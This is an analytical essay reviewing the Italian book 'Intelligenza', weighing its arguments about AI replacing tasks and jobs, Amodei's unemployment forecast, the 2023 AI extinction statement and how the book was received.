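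Tremolada asks why we insist on seeing AI as our substitute, and concedes that it partly is one, "Non sul piano delle relazioni umane, ma su quello del lavoro" ("not in human relationships, but in work"). He calls this the very bitter starting point of the book. But the two overlap more than he suggests, because in nursing, teaching or sales the relationship is a large part of the work. If he is right that AI can't replace people in human relationships, those jobs should be safer than most.

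He finds forecasters divided on how much substitution to expect. One camp treats AI as "tecnologia normale" ("normal technology"), no different in function from a toaster. This camp expects that AI will never be conscious or plot anyone's destruction, and that people will stay in control of it. The technology may improve fast, but the economy will change more slowly, because companies take time to adopt new tools and people take even longer to accept them. The name probably comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which have had much larger effects than the toaster.

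The other camp expects AI to have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did, and to destroy millions of jobs. Tremolada's most specific example is a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level jobs in the next few years and push unemployment as high as 20%.

For workers, much of the difference between the camps is speed. Employers can mostly manage an occupation shrinking by half over thirty years by not replacing people who retire. If it shrinks that much in five years, they have to dismiss people in mid-career, many of whom will be looking for the same few jobs at once.

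### Tasks, jobs and people

In the extract from his introduction that Il Sole 24 Ore published in English, Tremolada argues that the pessimists confuse tasks with jobs, and jobs with people. He says AI is very good at specific, repetitive tasks that a company can standardise, but a job contains many tasks, and a person can change jobs.

The first distinction is useful. A claims handler at an insurance company reads forms, checks them against the policy, telephones upset customers and decides which cases look suspicious. An AI system that reads the forms perfectly has taken over only one of these tasks, and concluding that it can do the whole job is the mistake Tremolada describes.

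But jobs can disappear even if AI never does a whole one. Suppose ten claims handlers each spend 40% of their time on forms. Once AI does the forms, six people can do the remaining work. The company may keep all ten if lower costs bring in more customers or if it wants claims settled faster, or it may keep only six. The outcome depends on demand for the company's service and on what its managers want, neither of which follows from the difference between a task and a job.

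His second distinction, between jobs and people, is true in the same limited way. Losing a job doesn't make anyone useless, but moving to another is much harder for some people than for others. A 25-year-old claims handler can retrain and benefit for forty years, while a 58-year-old with a mortgage and a specialised skill may have to take a permanent pay cut.

Beginners have a different problem, because they often learn a profession through repetitive tasks. In her preface, Zanella asks how companies should hire junior staff when AI "alza il pavimento" ("raises the floor") of skills. A newcomer with AI may produce decent work from the first week. But if the company gives the simple cases to a machine, it has to find another way to train the people who will handle the difficult ones.

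Tremolada's description of what AI does well is also too narrow for his own book, which has chapters on giving medical advice and writing software. Neither is especially repetitive. Zanella is more careful, because she writes that AI digests repetitive activities well "per ora" ("for now").

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI. Tremolada counts more than 350 signatories, the same figure Roose (2023) gave that day in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, for The New York Times.

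Tremolada writes that journalists translated the letter as "siamo praticamente estinti" ("we are practically extinct"). For once he doesn't blame the headline writers, because nearly everyone who knew the subject best had signed it. He is too lenient, since the letter gives no date or probability, and asking governments to reduce a risk is different from predicting a disaster.

The sentence also doesn't mention jobs, and neither does the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The release attributes the danger to more advanced future AI systems, and lists malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks. Tremolada goes directly from the letter to Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs, as if both made the same prediction. Yet AI could eliminate half of a country's entry-level office jobs without killing anyone, or in principle cause a catastrophe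 during full employment.

He replies that AI is not a meteorite, because people design, adopt, regulate and use it. Those who talk of extinction, he argues, are assuming an inevitable natural event, when we face an economic and organisational change that will be painful for some professions and liberating for others.

This is a persuasive answer to fatalism about jobs. A company that buys an AI system can use it to cut staff or to take on more work, and governments can pay for retraining or change the tax on employing people. Amodei's 20% would result from many such decisions, some of which could go differently.

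This doesn't answer the statement, because the signatories never called extinction inevitable. If they had, it would have been pointless to ask anyone to mitigate it. People also designed nuclear weapons, and governments control them, but a nuclear war could still kill a large part of humanity. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, used this comparison in the press release, saying that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should make the same effort with AI. He and Tremolada agree that people can influence what happens, and for Hendrycks that is the reason to worry early.

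Tremolada himself gives a counterexample, an extinction without a meteorite. Earlier in the introduction he mentions the sixth mass extinction, which many scientists believe is happening now, and stresses that human activity is causing it, not geology. He then calls AI the highest expression of human activity.

The harder question is whether people could keep control of AI systems much more capable than today's. Another passage in his introduction weakens his argument here. He writes that we do not yet know of AI "com'è fatta, come funziona e perché fa quello che fa" ("how it is made, how it works and why it does what it does"). The designer of a loom could explain every movement of the shuttle, but the developers of a language model train it on text and then have to test it to find out what it can do, so the fact that people made it is less reassuring. Tremolada raised this worry himself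 in his guardrails article. He could reasonably think that such capable systems are far off, or that developers will learn to control them, but he would need to argue for that, and the meteorite comparison doesn't support either view.

### Whether workers will adapt

His case ends with a forecast, although Zanella promises "Zero futurologia" in the preface. Tremolada expects people to adapt, badly and anxiously at first, and then by inventing new professions. He points out that the loom did not exterminate humanity and the internal combustion engine did not abolish work. Such machines forced people to do different and often more complicated things. He considers this ability to change roles our evolutionary superpower.

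Past experience supports his view that society as a whole finds new work, but for the people who lose the old work, "at first" can last for most of a working life. When power looms spread in early nineteenth-century England, handloom weavers' earnings collapsed, and many stayed in the trade for years on less and less pay.

The employment figures from *Fondatori* give his optimism some support, though they are more than ten years old. According to *Startup*, companies no more than five years old had created almost half of all new jobs in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over the previous decade, while older companies had cut jobs. Each new high-tech job was also said to produce five more among surrounding businesses. Jobs at start-ups were less secure, however, because these companies close so often that their employees frequently have to change company and role.

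Those jobs appeared while machines could do only part of what people could. Workers can change roles as long as there are new ones that people can fill better or more cheaply than machines. If AI learns new professions about as fast as people invent them, what happened after the loom and the engine is a poor guide to what will happen now. Tremolada's forecast depends on AI learning them more slowly, which his historical examples can't establish.

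The total unemployment rate would be slow to show who is right. A law firm that gives its trainees' research to an AI system may dismiss nobody and advertise fewer traineeships the following year. The first sign would be graduates taking longer to find office work, which could happen while the national unemployment rate was still low. In Italy that rate would be even less informative for now, because only about a fifth of people used AI in 2025, according to ISTAT.

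Research inside companies can show the change in tasks sooner. The technology trade association Anitec-Assinform and the university Politecnico di Torino (2026) reviewed the Italian data and conducted a qualitative study of companies that adopted AI early. This kind of study suits Tremolada's distinction between tasks and jobs, because researchers can ask what an employee stopped doing and what replaced it. But early adopters are not typical companies, and interviews with them won't reveal the jobs that other firms decided not to create.

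### Reception

Fondazione Pirelli, the tyre maker's foundation, reviewed *Intelligenza* briefly and very favourably in *Learning to work with ‘smart machines’*, calling it accessible and a must-read. The reviewer likes the authors' description of AI as a new colleague with a high IQ who doesn't know the way to the canteen, never stops at the coffee machine and occasionally makes a huge mistake.

The reviewer takes the book to mean that machines increase our ability to act, while we have to get better at judging, dealing with other people and taking responsibility. This is closer to Zanella's boxes than to Tremolada's argument about jobs, and the notice doesn't discuss the extinction statement or his reply to it. It reads more like a recommendation than a critical review. The extract in Il Sole brought the book to more readers, but Il Sole is Tremolada's own newspaper, so the extract doesn't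 show what independent critics thought.
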